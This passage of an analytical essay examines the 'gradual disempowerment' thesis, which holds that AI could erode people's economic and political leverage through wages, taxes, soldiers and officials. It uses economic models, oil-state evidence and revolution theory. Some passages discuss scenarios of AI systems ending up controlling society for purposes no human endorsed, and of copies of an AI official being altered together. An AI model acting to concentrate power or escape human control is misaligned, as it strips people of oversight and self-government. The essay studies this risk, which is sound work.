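A household that goes from earning wages to receiving an equal state transfer has the same income, but the state no longer loses anything if the household refuses to cooperate. Doubling the transfer makes the household richer but also gives it more to lose. In Emerson's terms, the household now depends on the state for its income, and the state no longer needs its taxes. Kulveit and colleagues infer that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

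The state also becomes dependent on the companies that pay the tax. These companies can threaten to move abroad or invest less, as large employers do now, and the threat is more serious when they supply most of the budget. Some of the leverage citizens lose therefore passes to the owners of AI.

The table leaves out the vote. In a working democracy, a government that cut off everyone's income would expect to lose the next election. Many retired people already live largely on public pensions and still have political power, but they live among working people who pay for those pensions and expect to draw one later. If nobody worked, the whole population would have to protect its income through elections without that support, while the state and the companies would have better means than ever of shaping what voters believed. Redistribution could still succeed, but it would depend on elections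 more than it does in today's welfare states.

### From less needed to powerless for good

The largest step in the argument is from institutions needing people less to people becoming irreversibly powerless. By Emerson's equation, people's power over an institution reaches zero only when its dependence on them does. A government that needs only a tenth as many officials still depends on that tenth. An institution that has no use for people's work may also still have reason to avoid their anger, as with the free houses in Critch's story.

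One critic on LessWrong thought the paper's mechanisms would probably produce a frightening concentration of power, but doubted that they would disempower everyone. He could not see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why politicians could not win elections by promising to feed people before building monuments to machines. He asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with AI in control for purposes no human endorsed. Without one, he felt the argument lacked an "existence proof".

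One author replied that he was sympathetic to much of this, but could still picture serious disempowerment even if the critic's assumptions about the world partly held. Another sketched a scenario in which a government deploys an AI slightly more capable than people, and factions disagree about whether its written principles should favour world peace or the national interest. The AI receives a muddle of both. The factions keep competing to edit the principles, and the system ends up devoted to the growth of one power structure, leaving everyone else permanently marginalized.

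The sketch is believable but only partly answers the critic. Humans might still run that power structure, which would make it a case of concentrated power. Whether humans or machines are in charge might make little difference to everyone else in the country. It matters more for the paper's claim, which concerns humanity as a whole, and for the choice of remedies, since a constitution that restrains rulers would not necessarily restrain machines. Debate on the paper often blurs the two cases. Another commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at around 40 percent, but that figure also included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy.

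People have lost power before and recovered it, so the claim that disempowerment would be permanent needs its own argument. The paper argues that decision-makers who keep people involved will eventually lose out to competitors who don't, so reversing course would require nearly everyone to act together. In his LessWrong reply, the author who offered the sketch treated the difficulty of coordinating as the main question. He thought people might be fine if coordination is easy, but might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open" if it is hard. The paper does not estimate how difficult it would be.

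In the same discussion, a reader suggested that people could escape by founding colonies in space, built with the help of AI while people still controlled resources. Small groups have left declining societies and founded new ones throughout history, and coordination is easier with fewer people. Another reader replied that colonies that depended on AI would face the same danger. Leaving also seems a weak protection for humanity as a whole, since at best it would help the few who could go.

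### Conflict and backlash

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the argument's main weakness is that people lose power without much resistance. His *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the paper together with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would slow it. In both, a company's growing wealth buys it political influence, which brings it more wealth, but layoffs never produce a movement strong enough to stop them. He regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

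Jedlička's alternative begins with how people interpret what is happening to them. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organize against it even if bad management was the cause. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one bloc and those it has displaced to form an opposing one. He calls the result a "social singularity" if the mere expectation of very powerful AI causes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, in which case forecasts of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

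He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' dispute, in which the union demanded rules on AI use. He adds that workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were.

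Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in the 2025 paper. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They argue that the process weakens resistance as it goes, because companies use their wealth to shape policy and opinion, and states gain so much influence over culture and behaviour that people find it harder to act together. Jedlička notes that they also expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent revolution, and that in their most extreme case they compare people to "cattle in an industrial farm".

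This argument gives a good reason to expect a late revolt to fail. If a state no longer needs human workers or police, a general strike does it little harm, and it doesn't depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. But the argument gives little reason to expect early resistance to fail, because people can use their leverage while institutions still need them to bargain for rules that preserve it, as some South Korean unions have tried to do. The paper has to explain why enough people would not do this in time.

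The best explanation is that workers may not see the need to resist early. A worker's bargaining position can hold steady while the machine that will replace them gets cheaper, and goods may be getting cheaper too. Jedlička's precedents don't show that early resistance works, either. The Luddites noticed the danger to their trade and fought, but power looms spread anyway. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and that an upheaval that governments suppress can strengthen the existing order and might even fix a society's path permanently. A failed revolt against AI could give a government the motive and the public support to automate its police.

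Jedlička's stronger objection is that he expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which fits badly with a process that is supposed to be "global and permanent". A defender of the paper would reply that countries which hold back will lose to those that don't. But countries can stay poorer than their neighbours for generations without disappearing. Competition would force every country down the same path only if falling behind left a country unable to defend itself, as it did for the Māori tribes that had no guns.

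## Economic leverage: work, strikes and spending

Employers pay people because they need workers, and people spend much of their pay on what other people produce. Companies therefore make what households want without anyone instructing them to. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this cycle. If machines do the work, people lose their wages, and without wages their spending can no longer direct what companies make. Companies could still sell to one another, as they do in Critch's production web.

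The same losses would weaken strikes and boycotts. People can also refuse to work in industries they consider harmful, which makes it harder for those industries to recruit. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that such industries could easily hire competent AI workers instead.

### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and his co-authors put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 percent and consumer spending's share at around 70 percent. Households can spend more than they earn from work because they also live on pensions, benefits, savings and investments. Their spending could therefore hold up for a while after wages began to fall.

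The 2025 paper describes labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century. Official figures for American businesses outside farming, a narrower measure, look less stable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of their output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Its earlier release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, gave a slightly lower figure for the previous quarter, presumably since revised. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the series peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960.

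Most of that decline came before modern AI, as the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the long decline to weaker unions and manufacturing moving abroad, with automation and potentially AI contributing more recently. A company that can move a factory abroad depends less on its workers at home, so the decline fits the idea that workers who lose leverage lose income, though it reveals little about how much AI has contributed.

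### Why wages could collapse early

Kulveit and his co-authors argue, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), that AI differs from earlier machines because it may also take over the more complex work that people used to move into. An earlier machine such as a calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. They draw on simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) to describe how wages might change over time.

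Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one doesn't easily make up for doing less of another.

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do. But it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Wages rise at first because the productivity effect is larger, then fall as crowding outweighs it. Eventually there are more workers than the human-only tasks require, and some have to take jobs that machines could do. These workers can earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. In the basic model any worker can do any task,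 so everyone's pay falls to that level.

Labour stops being scarce when

share of tasks machines can do = K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of work the economy's machines can do and L is the amount its people can do. If K is ten times L, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. In an example with that ratio and strongly complementary tasks, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, and reach their lowest level while about 9 percent of tasks still require people.

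Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
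| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The two AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity because the brain's capacity is finite. Machines that keep improving must eventually reach that maximum, and then wages collapse however much people save and invest. If instead there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages can rise forever.

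The collapse in wages comes early because automation outpaces investment. More machines make human labour relatively scarcer and raise wages, but building them takes time. As *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains, wages may fall if automation moves too quickly, even if it never reaches every task. In the scenario with a bout of automation, wages recover because investment catches up while there are still tasks that only people can do.

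When wages collapse in this model, they fall to the level they would have in an economy with no automation, not to zero. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, that level is a little over a third of the starting wage.

The model also implies that wages could collapse while workers as a whole still had enormous leverage, if they could organize a strike of everyone. Pay depends on what one more worker adds, whereas a strike's power depends on what the strikers can stop. Just before full automation, production still depends on a few tasks that require people. If everyone walked out, output would fall to zero, but a small strike would achieve little because workers from other jobs could take over. Workers would lose this leverage once machines could do the last tasks.

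Korinek and Suh extend the model to societies that reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, even though machines could do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. People would hold these jobs because of law or custom, so they would need political influence to keep them.

In another extension, workers differ in skill. A shrinking minority of "superstar" workers earns more and more, while automation devalues most of the workforce. A few groups might therefore win large pay rises while most workers lose their leverage.

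### Good wages without leverage

Conversely, people could earn decent wages but have little leverage because the economy hardly needed them. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AGI can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and a member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

In his model, a person's work still has value because it frees computing power for other uses. The wage can't rise above the value of the computing power needed to replace that person, much as the cost of a replacement limited what staff could win by threatening to leave. But the economy can keep adding computing power, so total output continues to grow while wages level off.

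In an invented example, an economy has 100 workers, and replacing each one takes 10 units of computing power. Each unit produces output worth 10, so each worker earns 100.

| Units of computing power | Output from machines | Output from people | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99,000 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

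The wage is the same in every row, but a general strike would cut output by half in the first row and by 1 percent in the last. Similarly, Restrepo writes that today "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but he thinks that after AGI nobody would miss our work.

Labour's share of income is a good measure of workers' collective leverage in an economy where people and machines each add their output separately. Today it understates that leverage. Workers receive a little over half of what American businesses produce, but if they all stopped working, nearly everything would stop. Their collective leverage could therefore fall much further than their share of income.

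Some jobs might remain entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it need not expand. He suggests energy production and logistics as examples of bottleneck work, and hospitality and the arts as examples of supplementary work. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves. That would be good for employment but not give people much leverage, since the economy could keep growing without more of their work.

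Restrepo's conclusion about labour's share is common. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) finds that labour's share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. The models assume that automation goes that far, so they don't provide independent evidence that it will.

Labour's share could also take a long time to fall. Restrepo uses an estimate of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and at least 10^15 for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion people have thousands of times the computing capacity of the world's computers. But a machine may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case labour's share would fall sooner.

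### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo, suggests that people could keep paid work even if machines were better at everything, because a machine doing one job can't do another at the same time. Suppose an AI system can check 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can check one contract or clean one room. The machine could check ten contracts in the time it takes to clean a room. Its owner would do better to keep it on contracts and pay a person to clean, at any price per room below the value of checking ten contracts.

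If checking a contract is worth $3, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of this argument. Restrepo does find that people keep earning wages, but he rejects the idea that people and machines would divide the necessary work between them, because the part left to people could not grow with the rest. Machines therefore have to do some of every essential job, so the cost of using them sets the price of human work.

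The argument from comparative advantage depends on computing power being scarce. If AI systems became so plentiful that checking a contract was worth only 30 cents, the most a person could earn by cleaning would drop to $3 an hour. That would do no harm if the price of everything the person bought fell as far, but the prices of land and energy might not, because AI systems use them too. People would still have work to sell, but their pay might not be enough to live on.

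Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could otherwise move to a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. He acknowledges the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

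Korinek and Suh find a larger effect. They add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives a tenth of all income. With this resource, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even in their business-as-usual scenario, where people never run out of tasks. The resource limits how much capital the economy can accumulate, so automation eventually outpaces investment. If people owned the land and minerals, they would gain as these became more valuable, but their income would depend on keeping that property.

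The two papers disagree less about wages than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy without any computing power. In Korinek and Suh's paper, wages collapse to the level of an economy without automation. Wages could therefore stay above what people would earn without machines and still fall far below today's level. Restrepo also allows for sudden wage drops on the way to AGI if software advances, rather than scarce computing power, determine when machines take over a task.

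### Giving up skills in advance

People may stop learning a skill before any machine can do the work. Kulveit and his co-authors call this anticipatory disinvestment. When a task looks like it could be automated, firms have less reason to train people for it and students have less reason to study it. They put their money and time into AI instead, which brings automation closer.

In the older worry about enfeeblement, people come to rely on machines, grow weaker and then lose control. In the gradual disempowerment account, people give up skills because they expect to lose their bargaining power. A hospital that expects software to read its scans in ten years might train fewer radiologists now. If the software is late, the hospital will be short of radiologists and will need the software even more.

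A shortage would also push up radiologists' pay, which should draw students back. Restrepo expects workers whose tasks machines can't yet do to earn large temporary premiums. But specialists take years to train, and students may not want to start if the premium could disappear before they graduate. Higher pay also gives the hospital more reason to automate. Anticipatory disinvestment could therefore give the remaining experts more leverage for a time, while making it harder for anyone to replace them later.

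Kulveit and his co-authors do not measure how much of this is happening. A fall in hiring of young workers could be one sign, because workers gain much of their expertise on the job. Firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run short of experts.

### Young workers and AI

Young Americans have been losing ground in jobs that AI can do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do.

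Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three groups. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

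The gap came mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mostly to assist their own work. Base pay changed little.

That pattern fits replacement by AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The occupations most exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT was released. But they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates instead. Allowing for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to the estimate, although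 the available measure dates from before 2020.

Education makes more difference. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed occupations lost about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only about 9 after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. It is hard to know which figure is better. The smaller one may be if graduates' job prospects worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, and the larger one may be if AI is especially good at what universities teach. Remote work is another possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that it accounted for much of the link between AI and employment, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could not reproduce that result in the payroll data.

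In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the most exposed occupations lost about 2 percentage points relative to the least exposed among the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The payroll sample showed a loss of about 13 points over the same period. That sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the true national effect could be much smaller. But the survey data end in 2024 and can't show whether the gap has widened since. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

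Even if AI caused the whole gap, employment figures would be only indirect evidence about leverage, because they show how many people firms employ but not what firms would lose if those people left. Reduced hiring suggests that firms can manage with fewer beginners, who have little to bargain with before they get a job. Stable employment among experienced workers could mean that firms depend on them as much as ever, or that machines are getting cheaper but are not yet cheap enough to replace them.

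Strikes and wage negotiations test workers' bargaining power more directly than payroll data do. For example, the South Korean unions that asked for protection against AI will find out whether employers need their members enough to grant it. Payroll data could easily miss such a settlement. Samsung's workers won their gains through bonuses, which the ADP measure of base pay leaves out.

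## Political leverage: taxes, soldiers and officials

People whom no employer needed might still influence their government, because governments depend on people in ways that companies don't. Governments need tax revenue, much of which comes from wages and from what wage earners buy. They need police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. They also need officials and judges to carry out and interpret the law. Kulveit and his co-authors identify these three dependencies in their 2025 paper and expect AI to weaken all of them by creating another source of revenue, equipping or replacing security forces, and doing the work of ministries and courts.

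Citizens can lose one of these three sources of leverage and keep the others. Some oil-rich governments have managed for decades with little tax on their citizens' incomes, but they still need human soldiers and clerks.

### Taxes and consent

The idea that taxation gives people influence owes much to the sociologist Charles Tilly, one of the paper's sources. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he traced a thousand years of European government back to the needs of war. Rulers needed money and men to fight, and their subjects were reluctant to provide either. Rulers could take some of this by force, but doing so was expensive and provoked revolts, so they also bargained. They confirmed the privileges of towns, consulted assemblies and granted rights in return for taxes. When states began to raise mass armies from their own populations, they had to bargain with far more people.

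In Tilly's account, representative government was largely a by-product of paying for wars, and rulers rarely set out to create it. This makes it a good historical example of implicit alignment. In a 1985 essay, Tilly observed that many newer states had received weapons and training from foreign powers in exchange for commodities or alliances, so their armies became powerful without first having to bargain with the population.

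Later work disputes parts of this history. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivals drive rulers to extract more, since rulers have reason to maximize their resources whatever the level of outside competition. Spruyt points out in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that states outside Europe formed much faster and under far more external pressure, so the European sequence may not apply to them. The argument about AI can survive both criticisms, because a ruler who wants money in peacetime must also get it from people, who can ask for something in return.

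Rulers who could use force still have reasons to want consent, as the political scientist Margaret Levi explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary" because people choose to pay but know that the state punishes those it catches not paying. They are more willing to pay if they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and expect others to pay too. Governments value this willingness because collecting taxes from a resentful population is expensive.

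An invented example shows how AI could reduce that value. Citizens owe a government 100 in tax.

| How the government collects | Revenue | Cost of enforcement | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people pay willingly | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| People pay only under threat, with human inspectors | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| People pay only under threat, with AI inspectors | 90 | 3 | 87 |

With human inspectors, the government gains 43 by keeping its citizens' trust, so it should be willing to spend up to 43 on keeping it. If AI can check every bank record cheaply, it gains only 1. Citizens would lose this leverage even if they all still had jobs and paid as much tax as before. Cheap enforcement could also arrive much sooner than the disappearance of wages, which is the focus of most discussion of AI and taxation.

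### Soldiers who can refuse

In February 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison mutinied after receiving orders to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing, but the government removed him and other commanders carried out the order. The difference fits Emerson's theory of power, because the Chinese leadership had other soldiers to turn to and the tsar did not.

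Automated forces would give every ruler an alternative to human soldiers. At first, the people who control and maintain the machines, such as a few engineers or a company that can switch off the software, might have enormous leverage over the ruler. But they would be unlikely to share the grievances of a crowd.

Soldiers can also withhold their service before a war begins. Levi extended her theory to conscription in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), arguing that people are more willing to fight for a government they consider fair. During the First World War, Australia's government twice asked voters to approve conscription for service overseas and lost both times, so it had to continue with volunteers. A government with enough autonomous weapons would depend less on people's willingness to fight.

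*Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of theories about why modern democracies arose and lasted, counts military automation and easier repression among the dangers of AI, but concludes that the large-scale automation of labour, with the inequality it may bring, threatens democracies most. The two dangers are hard to rank separately, though, because unemployed citizens can no longer strike and so rely more on protest, which works partly because human police may hesitate to suppress it.

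### Officials and courts

A plan that requires many people's cooperation gives them a chance to stop or expose it. Officials can delay an order, interpret it narrowly, resign or tell a journalist about it, and a judge can rule it unlawful. But officials don't reliably protect the public. They have carried out terrible orders, and they can obstruct a policy that voters want as easily as one that voters fear.

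Suppose each official involved in an illegal scheme has a half-percent chance of exposing it. If each decides independently, the chance that nobody talks is less than 1 percent when the scheme needs 1,000 officials and about 95 percent when it needs ten. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, and fear can silence a whole department, so large bureaucracies keep secrets more often than this calculation suggests. Still, replacing 990 of the 1,000 officials would remove most of the risk of exposure.

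Developers could build AI officials that refuse illegal orders and have no careers or families to worry about. But a thousand copies of one system would tend to make the same decision, so anyone who found a way to persuade or alter one could control them all. Protection against illegal orders would depend on the people who write the system's instructions, and perhaps on whether a court could still overrule them.

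### When a revolt is a credible threat

People can still threaten to revolt even if taxes, soldiers and officials give them no influence. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy around this threat. Acemoglu's lecture notes *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024) give a simple version in which an elite governs a larger, poorer group of citizens.

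The elite receives a share θ of the country's income. A revolt always succeeds in the model, but permanently destroys a share μ of the economy's productive capacity. Afterwards, citizens divide everything that is left. They therefore receive 1 − θ of the original income if they accept the existing order, and 1 − μ if they overthrow it. A revolt leaves them better off when

θ > μ

The revolution constraint holds when citizens would gain more from seizing the elite's income than they would lose through the destruction a revolution causes. The elite must then offer concessions or risk losing everything, but otherwise it can ignore the citizens.

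AI could raise both θ and μ. If machines replace workers, more income goes to the machines' owners and θ rises. Automated security forces could make a revolt far more destructive, and an economy that runs on a few data centres and power plants may be easy to wreck, so μ could rise too. The table uses invented figures for a country with a total income of 100.

| Situation | Elite's share (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | Citizens' income without a revolt | Citizens' income after a revolt |
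|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 25% | 60 | 75 |
| Inequality rises faster | 80% | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| The cost of revolt rises faster | 80% | 90% | 20 | 10 |

In the second row, citizens gain 30 from a revolt, twice as much as before, so the elite has more reason to make concessions. In the third row, the elite takes the same share, but citizens would lose half of what they have left if they revolted. AI therefore removes this form of leverage only if it raises the cost of a revolt enough to outweigh the elite's growing share of income.

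The elite can be a group other than the rich, such as white South Africans, dominant ethnic groups in many African countries or, at times, the Argentine military (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006, *Our Argument*). People who take power without being rich can use it to become rich, so a government that controlled AI could raise θ for its own benefit.

The size of the economy doesn't affect the condition for a revolt. If the economy were ten times larger, citizens would get ten times as much whether or not they revolted. In reality, comfortable people probably risk less for a larger share than hungry people do. The model leaves this out, along with the risk of being shot in a failed uprising, because its revolts never fail. It represents periods when a revolt is hopeless by setting μ to 1, which means a revolt would leave nothing to share.

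Those periods are important because, in the model, citizens can rarely organize to revolt, and the elite has no reason to keep its promises once the chance has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize in *Theory of Political Transitions* that redistribution today therefore doesn't guarantee redistribution later.

In the first row of the table, a revolt would bring citizens an extra 15 a year forever. If they value each year's income 10 percent less than the previous year's, the revolt is worth 150 to them. The elite offers 20 this year, but would have to offer it again only when citizens next had a chance to revolt. If that happens in one year out of ten on average, the payments together are worth 38, and citizens would do better to revolt. But if they could vote themselves 20 every year, the vote would be worth 200, more than the revolt. Giving citizens the vote therefore lets the elite promise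 future payments in a way that citizens can believe.

By this calculation, a government that uses AI surveillance to prevent most protests could make the remaining ones more dangerous, unless it prevents them all. The payments would be worth 110 if citizens expected a chance to act every second year, but only about 22 if they expected one in a hundred years. The rarer the chances, the less citizens can trust what the government offers when one arrives, and the more reason they have to act while they can.

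Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) apply the theory to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, and consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got the vote there. They accept that competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, and think other explanations are especially important for women's suffrage. Acemoglu rejects the idea that societies became democratic because they grew more enlightened, partly because democracy usually emerged from intense conflict.

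The basic model assumes that the vote cannot be taken away once granted, which makes it useful as a promise. If people won the vote because they could threaten a revolt, the threat may also help to protect it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that some Latin American military coups aimed to reduce redistribution. A right can still outlast the circumstances that produced it, because courts, parties and habits come to support it. It is much less certain how long it can last if people never regain the power to revolt.

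### Why rulers might want to take power back

In his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?", Ben Garfinkel used the same theory to predict that democracy would decline. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Garfinkel thinks industrialization explains much of the change, because it made democracy less of a threat to elites and made it more dangerous for them to refuse it.

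Farmers could take a landowner's estate and divide it up, but a factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefited from educated workers, so they had less reason to oppose tax-funded schools. At the same time, workers had crowded into cities where they could organize, and governments wanted them for mass armies. Long supply chains also made political disorder more expensive.

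Automation could reverse these conditions. Strikes and resistance to conscription would achieve nothing, and machines might suppress protests better than people do. Garfinkel also argues that elites would have more to lose from democracy, a point that is easy to miss in the 2025 paper. A large population living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution, and wealth would no longer have any plausible connection to hard work. Rulers would therefore have less need to respect people's political rights and a motive to remove them.

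He also thinks redistribution would be simpler and less disruptive than it is now. An automated factory may run just as well after a change of owner, so μ in the revolution constraint would fall, which could help citizens. But easier redistribution would also frighten the owners and encourage them to spend more on security. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

Garfinkel warns against putting much trust in any theory of why democracy spread. The long record of dictatorship is limited evidence too, because most of it comes from poor farming societies, and one reader asked how often two-century-old trends reverse. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less pessimistic about rich democracies. He expects AI to widen inequality and cause social tension, but thinks economic growth and capable governments may soften the effects.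 That depends on governments still wanting to respond, which Garfinkel doubts.

### Oil states as a test

The closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI profits is a rentier state, which is funded by outside income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. If people's influence comes from their taxes, oil-rich countries should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

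In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross looked for this pattern in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that exported more oil were more likely to have authoritarian governments, and not only in the Middle East. The same was true of exports of other minerals, but not of farm products and other commodities. He examined three possible explanations. Governments may use oil money to keep taxes low and hand out favours, to reduce demands for democracy. They may spend it on internal security. Or oil may make a country richer without the social changes that usually accompany growth.

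AI would resemble oil in the first two respects and could go further in the second. Oil revenue pays for policemen, who must still agree to do the work, whereas AI might replace some of them.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo rejected the claim that resource wealth promotes authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia can't separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences, so they used data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006 to examine how each country changed as its resource income rose and fell. They found no sign that oil reduced democracy, and in their main model its effect was slightly positive. Among 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, greater resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

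Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They objected that nothing can be learned about oil from most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did so as late as 1949. Even then, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits. Governments took control in a wave of nationalizations and new contracts in the 1960s and 1970s. According to one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from about half in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

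When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil had strongly hindered democracy since then. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. With a higher threshold of $500 worth of oil per person, the ratio was about five to one.

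They also found a flaw in the study of 53 countries. Many of those countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but the study overlooked that countries without oil changed much more. The gains in the 53 countries therefore don't show that oil was harmless to democracy.

The size of the effect is less impressive than the difference in transition rates. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break from 1980 to 1984 increased the drop to 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think these models understate the effect because they combine dictatorships with democracies, and other studies find that oil affects only dictatorships. They also say they can't prove that nationalization caused the change, because adequate records don't exist.

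The political effect of oil also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that in Latin America, oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and dictatorships with oil had been more likely to become democracies.

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and remained democratic. It was already a stable democracy when large oil discoveries began in 1969, and Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, lists it with Botswana among the more successful resource-rich economies. Its experience fits the finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but, on average, does not affect countries that are already democratic. Existing democracies might therefore be fairly safe from the fiscal effect of AI, while the citizens of dictatorships would lose one of their better chances of change.

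But Norway doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing people, because Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No oil state has gone as far as the scenario in the 2025 paper, since even the richest need people to run hospitals, ports and police stations. Some Gulf states have filled many of these jobs with foreigners who have few political rights, so a state can need people's work without giving them a say in government.

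Andersen and Ross's results suggest another difference between oil and AI. Oil seems to have begun hindering democracy when governments, rather than foreign companies, started receiving the profits. A country with no major AI companies of its own might lose tax revenue as wages fell and gain little from AI to replace it. Its government would still need its citizens' money, but they would have less to give. The comparison with rentier states fits best where a government owns the AI companies or can tax them heavily.

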